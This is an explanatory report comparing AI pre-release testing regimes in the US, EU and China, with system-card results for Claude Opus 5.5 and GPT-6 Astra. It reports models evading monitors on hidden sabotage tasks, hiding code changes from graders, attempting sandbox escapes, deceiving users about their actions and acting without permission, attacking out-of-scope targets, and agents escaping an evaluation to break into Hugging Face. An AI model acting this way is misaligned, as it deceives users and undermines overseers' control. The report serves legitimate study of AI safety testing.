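# Should AI developers run their own release tests beyond government approval, and who can check them?

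## What does a government check before an AI model is released?

Pre-release testing means examining a new AI model for dangerous abilities and faults before people outside the company that built it can use it. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Its developer trains it on very large amounts of text and other data instead of programming each ability, and so has to test the model to learn what it can do. At first, companies did this testing largely on their own. Since 2023, governments have set up testing bodies, and in 2026 members of the United States Congress proposed making release depend on what such bodies find.

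A release makes a model, or a changed version of one, available to users outside the developer. It often happens in stages, starting with a few trusted partners and ending with the public. During training, the developer saves successive copies of the model (checkpoints), and its staff often use a late checkpoint for company tasks (internal use) before any customer has access.

Approval, or a licence, is a government decision that a company needs before it can lawfully release a model. Government pre-release testing is a broader term for tests a public body runs before release, whether or not that body can block the release. In December 2026, the United States has a good deal of this testing but no approval requirement. Supplementary testing means the release tests a developer runs that no approval or law requires. Where no tests are compulsory, every release test a developer runs is supplementary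 until a legislature requires it.

The two main kinds of test are evaluations and red-teaming. In an evaluation, researchers give a model a set of tasks or requests and score its answers to measure what it can do or tends to do. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail. Testers usually do this with misleading instructions, role-playing and repeated questioning, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit harmful use or behaviour, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs.

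Developers usually publish results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model. Many also have a safety framework, a set of published rules on which test results require which precautions. Business Standard notes that much of the testing stays within the companies. This is why it matters to have external evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that test its models or examine its practices. Verification is an independent check that the developer ran its tests as stated and that the tests support its conclusions. If outsiders do this inside the company, with access close to an employee's, it is called an embedded assessment. Whether the tester is public or private, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

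### The United States: access by agreement

No US federal law requires developers to show a model to the government before release. The main official arrangement is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

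A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. This one measures "advanced cyber capabilities", which in practice means skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The agencies set a threshold, and the director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed it and become a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. The developer may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with the government to help strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

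The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that grants two days of access has still taken part. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft had 90 days. The period is also counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. The order sets no consequence for a bad result, and under the final clause of section 3, nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Cooley adds in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* that the order creates no new civil liability and does not cover AI governance beyond cybersecurity.

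That clause limits the order but not other statutes. The distinction mattered within weeks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators dated 9 July, records that the administration required Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The briefing does not name the legal instrument. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, identifies it as a Commerce Department letter that required export licences for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after researchers had found ways round their safeguards. That account comes from a small news site and needs better confirmation. The suspension itself is better documented, and it shows that Washington has some means of taking a model out of use even without a licensing system, but no standing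 procedure that a developer could read in advance.

The Congressional Research Service also lists ways the voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer may decline to take part, the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the problem. Outsiders have had little chance to judge how serious these gaps are because the White House has not publicly released the finished framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official announced its completion in August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before a briefing that month, though Semafor expected it to mirror evaluations already under way. *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, from the Croatian site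 tportal, cited Axios as reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Both accounts can be true if the companies saw a draft but not the final version.

The official quoted there said that the criteria for coverage and the method of the cyber test would go only to developers and researchers who need them. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Cooley contrasts this with the European Union, which publishes its criteria for sorting AI systems by risk. Members of the public therefore cannot tell which score makes a model covered, or judge whether a given release should have gone through the process.

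The hands-on testing builds on older agreements between five developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI were first, followed by Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. These tests are more informative than any an ordinary user could run, for two reasons. First, the companies supply versions with reduced safeguards, so testers can measure capabilities that the safeguards would normally block. This matters because a safeguard that holds on the day of release may fail a month later. Second, testers can work in classified settings, where they can use questions about weapons or intrusion methods that no company is allowed to hold.

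The first two agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service points out that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. CAISI can tell a company what it found, but the published descriptions mention no power to delay a release.

Britain has a comparable body, the AI Security Institute, set up after the 2023 summit on AI safety to test the most advanced models for their capabilities and the risk of misuse. It also depends on developers agreeing to share their models early. On 11 October 2026, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before release, and had then withdrawn the request. Reuters relayed the report in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's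 testing of AI models* (2026), but representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer its questions, so the story rests on one newspaper. If the report is right, a request from one government was enough to put another government's early access in doubt, without a change in either country's law.

The United States took two further steps in the autumn. On 29 September, Trump and several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists what the companies promised: internal controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is not a law and does not specify a common testing method. In October, the president's new AI task force, whose start Stan (2026) covered in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, told developers to report security incidents.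 These reports complement pre-release tests but cannot replace them, because they reach the government only after something has gone wrong.

### Bills that would tie release to a government decision

The most detailed proposal for a compulsory test is the American AI Security Act. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the bill on 18 September 2026. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, formally introduced it on 10 November.

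Under the plan Gottheimer announced, the Commerce Department would work with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials to write regulations defining which "covered foundation models" fall under the law. Before first releasing such a model, and again before deploying a substantially modified version, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. NSA reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. They would have 30 days and could extend the period once by another 30, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

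After the review, the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. The reviewers would have no fixed pass mark, so much would depend on how specific their recommendations were. A company told to "add monitoring for this class of request" could release within days, while one told to "remove this capability" might need months of retraining. If the government failed to finish the required review in time, the developer could deploy anyway. A company would therefore wait at most 60 days for an official answer, provided the regulations count the 60 days from when it hands over the model and do not let officials restart the count by asking for more documents.

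The lateness rule determines how effective the scheme is when the agency is busy. OpenAI proposed a similar scheme in June 2026, a compulsory CAISI evaluation with a deadline, though its evaluator could not block deployment at all. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, observed that such a gate is binding only to the extent that the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The same applies to the NSA under Gottheimer's bill, especially because it would also have to review modified versions. Without the lateness rule, an understaffed or unwilling agency could keep a model off the market indefinitely by doing nothing. But because of the rule, a lawful release under the bill would not prove that anyone in government had finished testing the model.

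Gottheimer argues that the state should do the work because outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The lack of clearances does limit these organisations when tests draw on secret knowledge of weapons. The capacity argument is weaker, since the NSA would also have to build much of the capacity it needs.

In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a broader bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. The draft would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged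 unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. How far the blocking power should reach and who should run the tests were still in dispute, and the negotiators had published no text. The draft is stronger than Gottheimer's bill on the most important point, because it would let the government refuse a release outright, but there is almost no detail yet on procedure to compare.

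The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further than either. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, temporarily halt the development of certain advanced models, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models, and each model would need approval before deployment. Officials could inspect a model, order the company to disconnect it from the internet, or have it altered or disabled. Some reckless violations would carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

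How many models would go through the approval procedure depends on how the act defines the systems it would ban. The summary that the sponsors circulated before introduction, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), covered systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and systems able to dominate humans. A regulator could read "match" very broadly. The ban would then cover the models that most need testing, and the approval procedure might have little left to approve.

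A fourth bill, the Frontier Act, deals mainly with audits and the licensing of outside assessors, but WLRN reports that it would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic has drafted its own proposal, which would let the government block or reverse deployments.

None of these had become law by early December. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, starting in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the Democrat Lori Trahan was reworking the Frontier Act and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January lapses, and its terms may change if sponsors reintroduce it. On 3 December the administration met the signatories of the voluntary accord. The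 companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### The European Union: duties without a permit

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets binding duties for providers of general-purpose models but does not require them to get permission before release. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and give it to the European Commission on request. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of the total calculation involved.

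The provider of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will. This deadline can fall well before release. The provider must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (in effect, red-teaming); assess and reduce systemic risks; protect the model against theft; and report serious incidents after release. A voluntary code of practice describes these duties in more detail. Companies that sign it send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time they place the model on the market.

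Developers run the tests themselves, and the European Commission reads about them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can restrict the model's availability or make the provider withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. However, the procedure does not begin with an official test, so a dangerous model may be in use for some time before one takes place.

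### China: a test with a pass mark

China has the clearest example of a fixed official test. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the cyberspace authorities. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, sets the security requirements for these services. It was developed from a February 2024 technical document, TC260-003, which is the source of the figures that follow.

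The provider compiles a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, which fall into five groups: content contrary to "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in services that need special reliability. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from this bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. Separate banks, each with at least 500 questions, are used to test refusals. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent (285) of a sample of 300 questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent (15) of 300 that it ought to answer. The second limit stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything remotely sensitive.

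The provider can run the assessment itself or hire someone to do it, and the authorities then review the filing. A developer can know what it has to reach before it applies, whereas American developers cannot know in advance what they would have to reach under the NSA's recommendations in Gottheimer's bill. The trade-off is a narrow test. It examines the content of answers, and a service can give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still reach the 90 per cent mark. The 31 risks do not include skill at breaking into computer systems, which is the whole subject of the American benchmark.

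| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Risks covered | Who tests | Can the government stop release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Voluntary, in operation | Cyber capabilities | NSA and other agencies | No, not under the order |
| CAISI agreements (US) | Voluntary, five developers | National security risks | CAISI | No |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Voluntary | Advanced capabilities and misuse | The institute | No |
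| American AI Security Act (US) | Bill | Cyber; chemical, biological and radiological weapons | NSA | Yes, until the developer carries out NSA recommendations; not if the review is late |
| Senate draft (US) | Under negotiation in September, no published text | Catastrophic risks | In dispute | Yes, subject to challenge in court |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Bill | Superintelligence and related dangerous capabilities | A new federal department | Yes, and development too |
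| AI Act (EU) | Law | Systemic risks of the largest general-purpose models | The developer; the Commission may run its own evaluation | No prior approval; the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall |
| Generative AI filing (China) | Law, with a national standard | 31 risks, mostly in the content of answers | The provider or a firm it hires; authorities review | Yes, for public services that must file |

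## What do developers test at each release, and when do they test again?

Developers run most release tests themselves, even where the law requires some of them. Testers choose a version of the model, measure its dangerous capabilities, try to break its safeguards, look for deception and check how it treats ordinary users. The company then decides whether to release the model and publishes the results.

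Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, is a useful example because its documentation is detailed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the company's full account of the tests, and Anthropic (2026) summarises the main results on its Transparency Hub, a website about its models.

### Choosing the version and the settings

A model keeps changing during training, so testers have to decide which checkpoint to test. Testing an early one leaves time to fix problems, but further training can make the results out of date. Anthropic ran capability tests on two partly trained checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as well as on the final model, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on the model's system card.

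The same model can also behave differently depending on where people use it. Anthropic runs many of its tests in two settings. It tests the model with no added instructions through the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products, and on its own website, claude.ai, where the model follows a system prompt (standing instructions from the company). In tests on disordered eating, Opus 5.5 was more likely than its predecessor, Opus 5, to judge users' bodies from pictures they shared, for example by commenting on whether a waist was slim enough for modelling. The system prompt on claude.ai reduced the problem, so a tester who looked only at claude.ai could have underestimated a fault that reaches people through other companies' products.

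Testers also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. Anthropic switches off its product safeguards when it tests for the most dangerous capabilities, much as companies reduce them for CAISI's tests. In a test of running a covert influence campaign, it used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. An ordinary version might have scored lower because it refused to take part. The variant was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Claude Mythos 5.1, a restricted Anthropic model.

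### Dangerous capabilities

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds for capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. Two of them, CB-1 and CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 covers the development of new weapons, which takes rare expertise.

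Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1. This is more a cautious assumption than a finding, made because the model is about as capable as earlier ones that the company already treated this way. Anthropic therefore has to deploy matching safeguards, including classifiers, which are automated filters that check conversations as they happen.

The decision on CB-2 depended more on expert judgement. Opus 5.5 scored about the same as Mythos 5.1 across the evaluations, and experts who red-teamed it found the same weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Opus 5.5 struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made errors that non-expert users did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce human experts. That is a reasonable inference, but outsiders have no pass mark to check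 it against. At least one of the weaknesses also looks fixable, and a version that read whole papers would need a new assessment.

A model would cross the threshold for AI research and development by replacing large teams of leading researchers or by making their work dramatically faster. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 a set of real engineering problems that its staff had already solved. The model scored 55.8 per cent, and Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score 85 per cent. The company also looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress due to AI, and did not find one.

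This is also where the outside testing is best documented. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It had API access for 10 business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of an AI research competition and a test of conceptual reasoning. Anthropic reports that METR's findings were consistent with its own.

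Anthropic did not pay METR for its work, and could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR says it did not set out to check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends). Its work therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion about research capabilities but is not an audit of the release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names a second external evaluator, Frontier Design.

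Opus 5.5 matched or beat both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber capability evaluation in the card. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of attack.

### Safeguards and hostile users

After finding a capability, testers check whether the safeguards hold. They look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to help with something it should refuse. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5 and describes its cyber safeguards as about as robust as those on Claude Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1. Even so, Anthropic temporarily set them to block more than usual while it worked on reducing false alarms. Most cybersecurity tasks go to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic plans to expand a programme that gives verified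 security professionals broader access. Because this caution also affects legitimate users, testers have to measure wrongly blocked requests as well as successful attacks.

Models increasingly work as agents and act on a computer instead of only answering questions. Anthropic tested its models on 61 harmful cyber-related requests, such as writing malware, and ran each request 10 times. Opus 5.5 refused 81.0 per cent and Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5 per cent. In another test, of 112 harmful computer tasks, Opus 5.5 refused 79.5 per cent and Mythos 5.1 refused 87.5 per cent. Both tests measured the models without the extra protection that Anthropic adds in its products.

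These results did not stop the release. Anthropic treats them as information about one layer of protection, whereas a result above CB-2 would have meant a different risk category. A bad score can have very different consequences depending on the kind of test, so readers of a system card need to know which kind they are looking at.

Agents also face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email telling it to forward private messages. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), attackers had a 1.0 per cent chance of succeeding against Opus 5.5 within 15 attempts. The figure for the small Claude Haiku 4.5 had been 83.2 per cent.

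### Deception, cheating and acting beyond instructions

A model can also cause harm without a hostile user. Anthropic looks for this mainly with an automated behavioural audit, which covered roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). Opus 5.5 had the best overall result of any model Anthropic has tested. Anthropic also broadened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents.

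A separate evaluation tested whether Opus 5.5 would try to leave its sandbox, a walled-off computer environment with only the access needed for a task. Another Claude model built situations that might lead it to do so. Opus 5.5 attempted to cross a boundary in 1.5 per cent of cases. Anthropic rated all of these attempts low severity because the model only read information, stopped at stronger barriers and reported what it had done.

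The tests for hidden tasks gave more mixed results. Researchers gave a model an ordinary job and a harmful side task, such as planting a secret way into a computer system, and an automated monitor tried to catch it. The monitor almost always caught Opus 5.5 when it could read the model's reasoning. With the reasoning hidden, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49 per cent of the time on one test, compared with 6 per cent for the newer and smaller Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's real monitoring reads the reasoning, so the first result is closer to how the company uses the model, but that result depends on the reasoning staying readable and honest.

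Anthropic also checks whether its models admit to cheating. During some training exercises, Claude had hidden changes to its code from the automated system that graded it. The company later gave models records of these sessions and, without mentioning the changes, asked them to summarise the work. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model released shortly after Opus 5.5, disclosed the changes 96.2 per cent of the time, and Opus 5.5 did so about as often.

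Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". It rated the risk "very low" until August 2026, when incidents during cybersecurity tests made it less certain.

### Everyday behaviour

Developers also test ordinary conversations, since most people will never ask a model for help with a weapon. These tests cover subjects such as mental health, child safety, elections and political bias, and developers count unnecessary refusals as failures too.

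Opus 5.5 was broadly similar to Opus 5, with small changes in both directions. On single requests that could reinforce disordered eating, it gave a harmless answer 95.64 per cent of the time through the API, down from 96.89 per cent for Opus 5. It was also slightly worse at handling requests about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Developers have good reason to publish results for each subject separately, because an average across subjects would hide the declines.

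### The decision and the system card

After the tests, Anthropic compares the results with its thresholds and decides which safeguards the model needs. It publishes these conclusions in the company's name, and the Transparency Hub summary does not identify who approved the release. When a model is not subject to licensing, the organisation that wants to sell it also sets the threshold and decides whether the model is below it.

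OpenAI follows a similar sequence, but with a different result for its flagship model. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" cyber level in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards and released the model.

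| What the developer tested | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2 and the AI research threshold | Critical level for cybersecurity |
| Hidden instructions | 1.0% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts | 99.79% of indirect attacks resisted, measured per query |
| Acting beyond instructions | Attempted to cross a sandbox boundary in 1.5% of cases | About half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks |
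| Avoiding monitors | Almost always caught when monitors could read its reasoning | Sometimes evaded monitors when told to carry out sabotage |
| Everyday behaviour | Broadly similar to Opus 5 | Better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of tests for users under 18 |
| Named outside testers | METR and Frontier Design | Gray Swan, on prompt injection |

Figures in the same row come from different tests, so they do not show which model is safer. For instance, the 1.0 per cent for Opus 5.5 is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 tries, while OpenAI's figure is an average over single queries.

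Google publishes similar documents, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for its newest flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests of an earlier flagship in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation. The framework also included an exploratory approach to misalignment. Anthropic's summary of Opus 5.5 does not list manipulation among the catastrophic-risk thresholds, although the company does test for influence campaigns.

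System cards can change after release. OpenAI had configured a set of health evaluations wrongly and corrected Astra's scores on them 19 days after publishing the card. It also added a warning that observing no failures does not prove the model is reliable in every setting. Anyone quoting a card should give the date of the copy they used.

No US federal law required the tests in these cards. If Opus 5.5 counts as a model with systemic risk under the EU's AI Act, which seems very likely for a flagship, its weapons, cyber and loss-of-control tests help meet a legal duty. The 85 per cent threshold for AI research is still Anthropic's own choice. Tests of political balance and of conversations about eating are harder to connect to the systemic-risk duties and appear to be voluntary.

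### When a changed model goes back to the testers

A developer may change a product every few weeks, and repeating every test each time would be slow and expensive. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to detecting dangerous capability levels "throughout the model lifecycle", so this duty continues after release. The companies' past practice shows more clearly how much testing a particular change receives.

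Anthropic mainly asks whether a new model is more capable than one it has already tested. It had concluded that Opus 5.5 was below the higher thresholds, and it applied that conclusion to Sonnet 5.5 because Sonnet 5.5 was weaker on most tests. It still ran new tests on Sonnet 5.5, including three automated ones for CB-1. It tested Haiku 5.5's chemical and biological abilities with automated tests only, without the human experts and participants it uses for frontier models.

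This approach reserves experts' time for the models most likely to be dangerous. Its weakness is that a model's overall capability does not always match its capability in a particular area. Haiku 5.5 was weaker overall than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, but it beat both at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, one part of a biology test. Sonnet 5.5 scored almost the same as Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's general capability index (167.93 against 169.12), yet Anthropic judged it far less able to help develop new weapons and gave it lighter biology safeguards. Developers can use an overall score to help decide where to test, but they still need a test in each dangerous area.

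Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the evaluation approach, so the method carried over, but Google may still have run the tests on the new model. In 2025, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that a fuller safety report would appear "once per model family". A governance expert quoted in the same article worried that specialised versions might then come out without separate results, even though extra training can make them behave very differently from the original. That year, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

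A model can also become more capable without new training. According to thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, GPT-5.5 Pro was the same model as GPT-5.5 with more computing power for each answer, and OpenAI tested it separately only where it expected the difference to matter. When OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents powered by Astra, it added an appendix to Astra's card instead of publishing a new one.

Developers can run even narrower tests when they change instructions or safeguards. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping. It rewrote the system prompt on claude.ai and reported that this partly fixed the problem. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, so Anthropic used the same test results for both wherever those safeguards were not involved.

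Developers may retest an unchanged model when they have better tests. OpenAI revised some of its alignment evaluations in September and published Astra's results on the new versions less than three weeks after the model's release.

Four hypothetical updates illustrate how these precedents apply. They are a guide to practice, but a framework or the EU code of practice could require more.

If a developer trained its flagship model for another two months and the result beat the old version at most tasks, the new version would get a full round of testing, as Opus 5.5 did when it replaced Opus 5. It would probably also qualify for a new government review under Gottheimer's bill, which covers substantially modified models.

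Suppose the developer leaves the model unchanged but gives it a web browser and permission to make payments. Tests of what the model knows would still be valid, but the developer would need to repeat tests of prompt injection, unauthorised actions and harmful requests with the new tools. It might also need to repeat cyber tests, since OpenAI's description of the Critical level depends on what a model can do with "the right tools and access". This update calls for partial testing, or possibly a nearly full round if the earlier capability tests used weaker tools.

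A third developer loosens its biology filter because it blocks too many requests from students. The model's underlying abilities have not changed, so the earlier capability results still apply if the developer measured them with the filter off. In that case, partial testing is enough, and the developer only needs to run new jailbreak tests on the filter and recount the requests it wrongly blocks.

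Finally, a developer corrects an outdated helpline number in its chatbot's system prompt. Someone should check that the new number works, but nothing in the companies' practice suggests that they would retest the model. If the same edit also told the chatbot to be warmer towards people in distress, it would be worth repeating the mental-health tests on the chatbot. The earlier results would still apply to customers who use the API without those instructions.

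## Which failures fall outside a government test?

A government test checks one version of a model for certain dangers at one point in time. It can miss a failure because officials do not test for that kind, because the harm happens before they receive the model, or because the developer changes the product after the test. OpenAI has had a well-documented case of each since April 2025.

### Deception and overstepping: GPT-6.1 Astra

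Official testing in the United States, existing and proposed, focuses on cyberattacks and on biological, chemical and other weapons. When Executive Order 14409 came out in June, Rep. Josh Gottheimer gave cybersecurity risks and the potential to create new bioweapons as examples of dangerous capabilities (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). A model could pose no cyber or weapons risk and still be unfit for release because it exceeds its instructions or misreports its work.

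OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, for faults of this sort. It had meant to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan after internal tests, and other outlets relayed its interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns* reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did worse in tests of whether it follows human instructions and intended goals. It sometimes gave users an inaccurate account of what it had and hadn't done, and it carried on with tasks without asking permission. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it relied on external tools when doing so was unsafe.

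An agent asked to tidy a shared folder might delete a colleague's files without permission, then report that it only renamed them. This takes no skill at hacking or biology, so a test of those skills would not reveal the problem.

GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "laziness", the industry's word for taking shortcuts or giving up when a task becomes hard, and this improvement may be connected with its faults. Jain told the Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A model that has learned to persist might treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. This is only a guess, since OpenAI said it still had to investigate the cause of the decline.

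The little public evidence about the tests comes mostly from one interview with a manager at the company. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not name the two safety evaluations in which the model had done worse. Without the scores or the pass mark, outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short. The decision to scrap the launch is still unusual. Anthropic had earlier withheld a Claude model, but for its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, which an official cyber test would also measure.

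It is not publicly known whether any government tested GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) attributes the decision to shelve the release to internal testing, and neither it nor the other press reports mention an official test. An undisclosed test could have taken place under OpenAI's agreement with CAISI.

British tests of the previous model help show whether an official test could have caught these faults. The AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity tasks before its public release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that others rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests.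 In some runs, Astra attacked simulated targets after testers had told it that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway.

The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it noted that Astra's awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of its behaviour. Officials can still measure overstepping if they choose to. A similar test of GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have caught some overstepping in cyber tasks, but it would have revealed much less about whether the model tells an office worker the truth about a spreadsheet. The American benchmark seems even less likely to detect such faults because, according to its published description, it measures how well a model can attack, and a model can score highly without ever attacking anyone unasked.

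Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would receive information about the developer's own safety tests, so a reviewer might well read about a result like OpenAI's. It is unclear from the published summaries of the bill whether the NSA could base a recommendation on anything besides cyber and weapons capabilities. In September, Gottheimer and Lawler announced a separate bill on agents, the Stop Rogue AI Act. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that on 17 November, a week after introducing the American AI Security Act, Gottheimer listed accountability for rogue agents among the areas where lawmakers could still pursue legislation. He evidently does not think his testing bill settles how to handle rogue agents.

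### Harm during training, testing and internal use

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers use. Eastern Eye reports that more than 1,000 agents were involved. No customer had asked for the attack. The agents were trying to complete a test OpenAI had set.

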